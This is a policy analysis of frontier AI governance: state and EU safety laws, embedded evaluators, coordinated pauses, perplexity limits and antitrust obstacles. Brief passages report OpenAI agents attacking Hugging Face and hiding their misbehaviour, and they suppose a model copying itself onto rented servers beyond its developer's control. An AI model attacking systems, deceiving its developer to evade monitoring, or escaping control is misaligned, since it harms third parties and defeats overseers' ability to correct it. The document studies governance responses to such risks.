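More recently, in September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

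thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Apollo, for example, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between leading AI companies and the American government, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. So the practice spread within about two months, but in a weaker form and perhaps partly for political reasons.

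Rivals sometimes also borrow each other's methods. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likens this to the written "constitution" that Anthropic uses for Claude. The comparison is the journalist's, and OpenAI may have reached the idea independently.

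The precautions that have spread so far are mostly documents, filters and limited outside access. Anthropic says its current safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so a rival could copy them without falling far behind. Expensive precautions are less likely to spread this way. In its own policy, Anthropic promises only to try to match a competitor's better safeguard when doing so would cost no more than it cost the competitor. A company's example can also discourage others from committing to precautions. After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, thezvi reported that some observers were asking why any other company should make such a commitment.

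### Why governments also favour speed

A government could keep competition from eroding precautions by requiring everyone to take them, but governments compete too. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) draws on a report in which the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, found that every major power had chosen innovation over safety in 2025. Reddy attributes this to "creative insecurity", Mark Taylor's term for the way an outside threat leads rival groups within a country to unite behind new technology.

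Reddy argues that insecurity reinforces itself both at home and abroad. A government that fears falling behind supports its AI industry, and this support attracts investment and makes the country's AI more capable. That alarms other governments, which do the same, and their progress makes the first government feel less secure again. Insecure states also refuse binding commitments, so international agreements become weaker and reassure nobody. Reddy sees this in the AI summits that began at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, where commitments weakened as the declarations became broader.

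Public pressure pushes companies toward safety, because people demand rules once they see AI cause harm. But harm takes time to become visible, and by then a richer industry can lobby harder against regulation. Capable models have also spread to thousands of companies, which makes them harder to regulate.

Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, attributes delay partly to most states' fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. It also cites David Collingridge's argument that a new technology is easy to control early on, but hard to control by the time people know enough about its dangers to justify it.

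Reddy's account diagrams causes without measuring them, so it can't show how strong each influence is. It does identify factors that could change the outcome, such as better monitoring, which would let governments respond sooner. Another is a single alarming event. Reddy cites the discovery that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit software flaws by itself, which prompted governments to consider oversight before release. In that case, governments reacted to a demonstrated capability before a disaster occurred. If tests didn't reveal a danger in advance, governments would still be reacting after the harm had happened.

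## When each company and government sets its own rules

Developers already work under fragmented standards. Each company writes its own safety policy, three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union and China regulate it quite differently.

The harm depends on how the rules differ. If two regulators ask for nearly the same thing, the developer does some work twice. If one requires what another forbids, the developer has to leave a market or break a law. If no rule covers a dangerous activity, the developer saves money and the public bears the risk. Companies that complain about a patchwork of laws usually mean duplicated work, which costs them money but doesn't in itself make anyone less safe.

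### How companies define the same danger

Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and each has two thresholds for this risk. The lower one covers help for people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and the higher one covers help with new weapons. The companies define the higher threshold differently. Anthropic's covers models that could help moderately resourced groups with expert backing. OpenAI's, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process of making one without human involvement.

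Suppose a test showed that a model gave real help to a well-funded team modifying a known toxin, but not enough for them to make anything as dangerous as the worst natural agents. That result might cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

The two companies' policies can also differ from the law. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A risk could therefore fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm and still be catastrophic under California law.

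This may be one reason to write a separate document for the law, as Anthropic did with its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control.

SB 53 also gives companies an incentive to promise less in their compliance frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each failure to follow its own framework, so a promise there is enforceable, while the same promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy may not be. The law does ban materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including in its other policies. But it lets each large developer define its own capability thresholds,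 so two companies can set different thresholds and both comply.

Company policies also leave gaps between them. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that they handle each hazard separately and focus on the company itself. For instance, they have no clear plan for a model that copies itself out of the developer's control but then fails to improve itself. He warns that if each organisation plans its own emergency response, the plans may duplicate or contradict each other. He proposes that developers, cloud companies and government agencies file their plans for a set of scenarios with a public registry. Companies could keep their separate policies, and conflicts between the plans could be found before an emergency.

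### The main laws compared

The California and New York rows of the table follow the text of SB 53 and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois row follows Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European row covers the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. For China, the table uses the Interim Measures on generative AI services, the nearest equivalent among several Chinese rules.

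| | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU; safety duties above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect weights, report serious incidents to regulators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California (SB 53) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
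| New York (RAISE Act) | As in California | Same framework and reports; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | As in California | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | As in New York | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| China (Interim Measures) | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China; no computing threshold | Control content, use lawful training data; security assessment and filing for services that could sway public opinion | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws | August 2023 |

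The operations are the individual calculations a computer performs in training, and 10²⁶ is a hundred trillion trillion of them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed that figure, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so they cover post-training, which now uses a lot of computing power.

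The European code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most of the major developers signed it, but Meta declined to in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

### One model's path through the rules

Suppose an American developer with several billion dollars in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it in March 2028.

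New York and Illinois both require a disclosure statement naming the company's owners and contacts, and both charge the company a share of the regulator's costs. The company must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. California has no such requirement. A company whose model is over the EU threshold must also notify the European Commission. It has to file each of these separately, though much of the information is the same.

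A developer can meet most of the safety framework requirements with one document. The three state laws list the same ten topics in the same order, from capability thresholds to the security of model weights, and the European code calls for a similar document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws mainly on the European code and, to a lesser extent, on what company policies have in common, which suggests that one text could be the basis for all of them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already covers both California and Europe.

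While its own staff use the model, the developer sends California, New York and Illinois a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The same summary should satisfy the requirement in all three states. The developer can set a different reasonable schedule for California without the regulator's agreement, but needs that agreement in New York and Illinois.

**Release.** All three states accept a system card, the technical report that developers usually publish with a new model, if it contains the required information. Illinois also calls for machine-readable risk summaries. California requires disclosure to the public, but the AI Act requires disclosure to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), so the developer needs another version for Europe.

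Deadlines for reporting a serious incident vary by jurisdiction. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours but requires the company to send the report to two bodies. The European code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A company that prepares one report for the shortest deadline can adapt it for the others. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

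Only Illinois requires the developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

Little of this would help in China. The company would need a separate security assessment and filing there, and would have to meet content rules that have no American counterpart. The problem rarely comes up, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China.

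The developer can therefore write its core safety documents once and adapt them. It still has to repeat the registrations and prepare a separate European submission, and the audit is entirely new work.

### What differing rules cost developers

There are few solid figures for what frontier developers spend on compliance. The best-known estimates, both from 2021, concern uses such as recruitment software and are little help in estimating the cost of testing a frontier model. A study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, put the total cost of the AI Act to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the Commission's study objected that this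 misused their figures.

If complying with every regime in the table except China's cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and 0.05% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Duplicated rules therefore matter far more to a company that has just crossed the threshold than to OpenAI. Risse found the same pattern with American privacy law.

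Besides costing money, compliance could delay a release, but none of the three state laws makes a developer wait for approval, and the developer can publish the required report on the day it releases the model. Fragmentation of this kind is much less of a burden to a developer than a six-week delay to a training run.

The state penalties are also modest. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. New York's penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A large developer could treat these penalties as a business expense, although bad publicity might cost it more. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the European maximum is at least 15 times California's maximum for a single violation, and it rises with revenue.

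Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot there months later than in the United States in 2023, after a privacy regulator raised concerns. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new multimodal model from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. That dispute was mainly about training on Europeans' personal data. These cases show that developers will withhold products when rules differ, but because privacy law caused both, they don't show that safety rules have the same effect.

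SB 53 has had no obvious effect of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco and have kept releasing models since it took effect. Moving would not help them much anyway. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the act covers models that operate even partly in New York, so a developer's headquarters alone does not decide whether it applies. A company would have to stop serving some of its best customers to avoid such a law.

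### Conflicts and gaps

Conflicts between these laws are rare, because a developer that meets the strictest version of a duty usually satisfies the others too. The three states have also tried to avoid clashing with any future federal incident-reporting rules. Each can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, though Illinois would require the federal system to include independent audits.

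A conflict is most likely with a Chinese developer. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring say the state laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in those states. If Alibaba trained a model above the threshold and offered it in Illinois, it would have to hire an auditor. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act, gives that auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, judges that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If an auditor needed that access, Alibaba might have to choose between offering the model in Illinois and satisfying the Chinese government.

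Gaps are more serious, and some exist because the states have the same rules. Under all three laws, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. So a foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model's weights, and the developer might not have to report the theft to any of the three states until someone was hurt as a result.

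SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack injured nobody, and the harm itself would have made it reportable only if it had been catastrophic. The attack might still have qualified under the clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The agents did hide their misbehaviour, but the clause applies only outside tests designed to elicit such deception, and only if the behaviour shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's lawyers could probably have argued either way. New York's much shorter reporting deadline makes no difference to an incident that falls outside the definition.

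Another gap is the revenue threshold. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it would not need a safety framework or a published risk assessment. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

### Convergence towards California

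New York lawmakers passed a rather different version of the law in June 2025, described in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains the later change to a revenue threshold. The original penalties in the table come from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, a weaker source.

| | New York, original | New York, final | California |
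|---|---|---|---|
| Size of developer | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for most duties | Same as New York's final version |
| Harm to people | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Models made by distillation | Covered if the developer spent at least $5 million | No separate clause | No separate clause |
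| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

Governor Kathy Hochul said the original version of New York's law would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version covers smaller disasters than the original, but moving closer to California's law weakened it in most other respects. The distillation clause was potentially important because distilled models are cheap to make and can reproduce much of what a frontier model can do.

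Earlier, California lawmakers had likewise narrowed SB 53 to answer its opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They dropped independent audits, which would have been required from 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

The trend partly reversed in July 2026, when Illinois adopted California's definitions, New York's deadline and penalties, and the audits that both states had given up. Its whistleblower rules follow California's and go a little further, while New York has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

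Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says California and New York require identical safety frameworks and model reports. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law "another unique state standard", mainly because of its 72-hour deadline. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". "Patchwork" seems too strong for three laws that share most of their definitions and differ mainly in deadlines, registration and audits.

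The similarity may not last. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul is considering emergency shutdown mechanisms for models that get out of control. Developers would find a shutdown mechanism harder to adapt for each state than a document, because it is part of how they run their models.

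### Europe's influence abroad

The "Brussels effect" is the EU's ability to set standards that others follow. Foreign governments may copy European laws, or companies may find it easier to apply European rules everywhere than to run two versions of a product. Chatham House finds that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Europe has few frontier developers, and many of the governments that might have copied its laws have moved away from strict regulation or sought closer ties with the United States or China. Chatham House also describes the code of practice as highly contested and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.

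This fits what has happened in America, where New York and Illinois copied California. But there are faint signs of European influence. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat developers that agree to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act as complying with a state requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit to the independent audits that the largest online platforms already undergo under the EU's Digital Services Act, though the similarity doesn't prove that Illinois got the idea from Europe.

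Europe may influence companies more than it influences governments. Most major developers signed its code, and METR based its model framework mainly on that code. If developers write one safety framework to satisfy the EU and publish much the same text in California, Americans get some benefit from European rules without any American legislature adopting them.

### One authority or many

In their 2020 paper *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of environmental, security and trade agreements to examine whether one central body should govern AI internationally. They found good arguments on each side. A central body has more political power, avoids duplicated work, and helps small countries that can't afford to send experts to a dozen separate forums take part. But it tends to be slow to set up and hard to change,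 and it may have to weaken its rules to attract enough members.

When many bodies set rules, a country or company can choose the one that suits it best. This can undermine strict rules, but it can also let reformers bypass a body that has stopped working. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could do better than fragmentation, but that a bad one could do worse if it became locked in.

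The political economist Elinor Ostrom made the best-known case for overlapping authorities. She argued in 2009 that cities, states and countries should act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty, because they could try different policies and learn from one another. She accepted that some would free-ride and that polluting activities might move to places with weaker rules.

American AI law has followed this pattern so far. Anthropic (2025) said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork but supported California's SB 53 because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". A single national law passed in 2025 might well have left out independent audits, since both California and New York did. Because Illinois could legislate separately, other states can see whether audits work there and copy them if they do.

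The argument that one strict authority helps everyone works well for disclosure. Once Illinois makes a developer publish an audit, people in California and Europe can read it too. The argument is much weaker for rules that slow development, because a developer that sold nothing in New York could ignore a waiting period there, and so could any government building its own models in secret.

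## Agreements among developers and the limits of competition law

Developers could agree among themselves to slow down without waiting for a law. Like a compulsory waiting period, an equal delay would keep them in roughly the same order, but they would lose ground to any developer that hadn't joined.

An agreement of this kind needs five parts:

- a measure that every developer can apply in the same way;
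- a trigger, meaning the value of the measure at which a duty begins;
- a required action, such as a 60-day wait;
- a check on whether each developer has taken the action;
- a consequence for any developer that has not.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out a nearly complete design for an agreement among developers. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and tell the others, who would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. In one version, a single auditor would test every company's models. If the scheme is voluntary, a developer that refuses to pause risks little more than bad publicity.

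### Pledges that depend on other signatures

A company can promise to slow down on the condition that enough of its rivals make the same promise. Until they do, it isn't bound, so signing doesn't put it at risk of being the only developer to slow down.

Whether a developer keeps the promise afterwards depends on what it could gain by racing. In the earlier two-developer example, mutual care is worth 50 to each. If each would lose 300 in a catastrophe, racing against a careful rival is worth only 31.5. This is an assurance game, where a conditional pledge works well because neither gains by cheating once both have signed. If each would lose only 100, racing against a careful rival is worth 61.5, and the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both might willingly sign, but each would then do better by racing in secret.

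A deposit could change that. Each company would leave money with a third party and forfeit the money if the third party caught the company racing. Cheating gains a company 11.5 in this example, so a deposit of 12 is enough if the third party catches every cheat. If it catches only one in four, the deposit has to be more than 46.

With more than two developers, the number of signatures required also matters. Suppose five developers are considering a pledge that takes effect once four have signed. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather race while the other four slow down, so the pledge may never get four signatures. Requiring all five removes that temptation but lets any one company block the agreement. One probably would, given that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI helped stop a self-regulatory body in August 2026.

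For years, OpenAI's charter has committed the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first, and to start helping it (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, so no rival can rely on the promise when making plans.

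### What the current proposals leave out

None of the four main arrangements has all five parts.

| | Amodei's second step | OpenAI's thresholds | White House Accord | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | None in his outline | Perplexity, with other tests | None reported | None |
| Trigger | None in his outline | Promised, but without a number | None reported | None |
| Action | Common standards and a limit on the rate of progress | Stop until safeguards or monitoring are good enough | Internal controls and a board committee | Share information and fund research |
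| Check | Embedded evaluators | None named | Outside auditor | Few public details |
| Consequence | None without government help | None named | None in law | None |

As the second step in his September essay, Amodei asks frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". He says that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. This was a change of position from January, when, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on. Puel describes the steps that Anthropic took by itself in September as modest.

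**OpenAI's thresholds.** OpenAI has gone furthest with perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the last model as if it were choosing between 2.1.

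Pachocki expects further leaps in ability between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and stay within it until they reach a concrete monitoring milestone, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

Perplexity is useful as a measure because models can keep improving on it, while they soon reach the top of most tests. It also captures progress from better methods as well as bigger computers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who prefers it to counting computing power, since more efficient use of computing seems to explain much of the recent acceleration.

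Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses, including the two that InfoCom reported. Labs' scores are hard to compare partly because OpenAI tests its models on a snapshot of its own code. A rival could run the same test only if OpenAI shared the code or the rival shared its model. An outside body could test every developer's models on a secret set of texts, but a developer whose training data happened to resemble those texts would still look more advanced than it was. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no figures from other labs are available.

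A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's own graph, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed GPT-5.2. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the measure may work better now, but a perplexity limit would give developers a strong incentive to focus on post-training instead.

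The score also doesn't correspond to any particular task. Some text is unpredictable, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. If it is 0.6, a drop from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same drop removes about a sixth. Developers would therefore have to choose a limit without knowing whether it was strict or lax.

Outsiders raise similar doubts. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says the labs' scores are not directly comparable. Using other tests alongside perplexity, as OpenAI proposes, would help with most of these problems but leave more room for argument about whether a model had exceeded the limit. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much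 smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman haven't said where the first limit should be or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with President Trump, on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the Accord's terms. The three companies whose leaders had opposed the self-regulatory body in August all signed, which suggests that the Accord attracted them partly because it requires little of them. But it does give developers a place to negotiate. Altman says the signatories agreed to establish safety standards and best practices, and he wants them to discuss perplexity as part of that work.

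**The Frontier Model Forum**, an industry non-profit, is the oldest of the four. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It supports independent safety research through a fund, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information. Members who learn about a danger early can fix it sooner, but none of them has to slow down.

### What embedded evaluators have seen

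Embedded evaluators are the most developed of the missing checks. Amodei wants them to confirm that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, although those supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers and the evaluators would be there at the company's invitation.

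Evaluators have already seen material that companies normally keep private. In its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, METR described more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged, and how the agents reasoned. METR also learned enough during its months inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's progress. Evaluators have more difficulty publishing what they see. Apollo, for example, faces limits on what it can report from OpenAI.

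These arrangements suit an audit of one company better than an agreement between several. If Apollo published its two reports on OpenAI two months apart, a rival might not learn that OpenAI had broken a six-week pause until the pause was over and it was too late to respond. A short statement every week or two on whether the company had kept to the limit would be more useful to rivals and would reveal very little about the company's research.

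### Agreeing on responses in advance

Developers could also prepare together for safeguard failures, using the registry of emergency plans that Mengesha proposes. An independent panel with changing membership would write the scenarios for the plans. Each organisation would state in its plan what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside, and a public authority would compare the plans. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

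Suppose a model has copied itself onto rented servers. The developer's plan might rely on the cloud company to shut the servers down within an hour, while the cloud company's plan might be to wait for a government order. Each plan looks sensible by itself, and only someone who read both would notice that nobody would shut the servers down in the first hour.

Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing. Companies could also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. A conditional pledge needs such a deposit in a prisoner's dilemma, and the bonds would give companies a financial reason to act that merely exchanging documents through the registry would not.

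He also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough between them to prevent a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they all preferred to cooperate. AI developers face similar uncertainty because nobody knows which perplexity score is dangerous. If they agreed on a limit, they would know where to stop, but a sceptical company would remain unconvinced that stopping there was necessary.

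The registry has weaknesses, most of which Mengesha acknowledges. The scenarios may be wrong, companies may file plans they can't carry out, and a complete set of plans may make everyone overconfident. But the registry can start with a few willing companies, and they mainly have to disclose their intentions, which is much easier than giving up six weeks of progress.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

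Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. An agreement to train fewer or weaker models looks much like a limit on output, which is the first concern on Felstead's list. The others are price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information.

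Safety is a weaker defence for an agreement to limit competition than it seems. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing was dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

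Authorities have also acted against companies for slowing technology. In 1969, the American government accused the big carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing, with Daimler, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases the technology would have protected the public, so a court might be more lenient toward an agreement to slow dangerous AI. However, the European treaties list limits on technical development among the things competitors may not agree on.

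Shared standards carry less legal risk. Cullen O'Keefe's *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation* (2021) explains that an agreement not to make certain products is usually illegal per se, but that the Supreme Court has sometimes applied the more lenient rule of reason when professions regulate themselves. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021), which focuses on European law, likewise finds that the legal risk depends on the form of cooperation and that careful design can reduce it.

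American statutes make a similar distinction. A 1984 law requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and if a venture notifies the authorities, successful private plaintiffs can recover only single damages instead of the usual triple. A shared laboratory for interpretability research could qualify, but an agreement to slow down could not, because the law excludes restrictions on members' other research unless they are needed to protect shared secrets. A 2004 amendment extended the protection to organisations that set standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

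AI developers can break competition law if they use a standard to shut out a competitor. Makers of steel conduit once filled a standards meeting with their own recruits to keep plastic conduit out of the American electrical code, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to the company that was sued. AI developers would be safer if independent experts wrote the standard and small companies had a say.

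The line between a standard and a slowdown is not always clear. If each developer may proceed as soon as people can monitor its own model, developers still compete, and the first to solve monitoring gets ahead. If nobody may cross 0.70 until the whole field reaches a milestone, even a developer with excellent safeguards has to wait for the others. OpenAI's November post seems closer to the first rule and Pachocki's essay to the second, so lawyers might assess the two proposals differently.

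A company that pledges to pause if its rivals do is making them an offer. If they accept, a court could find the kind of agreement that the Sherman Act covers. A company that pauses independently, for its own reasons, doesn't raise this problem because it hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals.

### What developers have asked for

OpenAI evidently took the antitrust risk seriously. The company asked members of Congress whether coordinating an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to a *Wired* report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To 'Pace' AI Development*. Abdullahi (2026) gives the same account in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*.

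On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, seemed to contradict this. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, he said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks and didn't need an antitrust waiver. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a slower pace. The two positions are compatible if safety work needs no exemption but a joint slowdown might need one. On 7 October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

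AI developers are unlikely to get a broad exemption from competition law soon. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition authorities, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a much narrower exemption, for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy American models. Bloomberg reported that their proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. It would protect a company that warned its rivals about a dangerous model, but not an agreement to stop training one.

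Talking about a slowdown has already led to litigation. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit reported nine days after Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers. They will need to prove an agreement, and the public endorsements of Amodei's essay are weak evidence of one because none named a rate of progress. Still, Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies from lawful cooperation, and Anthropic asked for official guidance on the subject as early as 2024.

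Regulators could give some of that guidance without a new law. An article in Lawfare proposes that the FTC and the Department of Justice state that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. According to a submission from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. Developers can also ask the Department of Justice whether it would sue over a planned agreement, but a favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs like those in the September case from suing.

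### The cartel objection

Beyond the legal details, Ferguson thinks the companies are "asking for barriers to entry" to protect themselves from challengers. Lehane replies that companies in other industries, such as airlines, have often helped each other with safety. That is a good defence of sharing information about accidents, but not of agreeing to slow AI development, because airlines don't agree to delay better aircraft.

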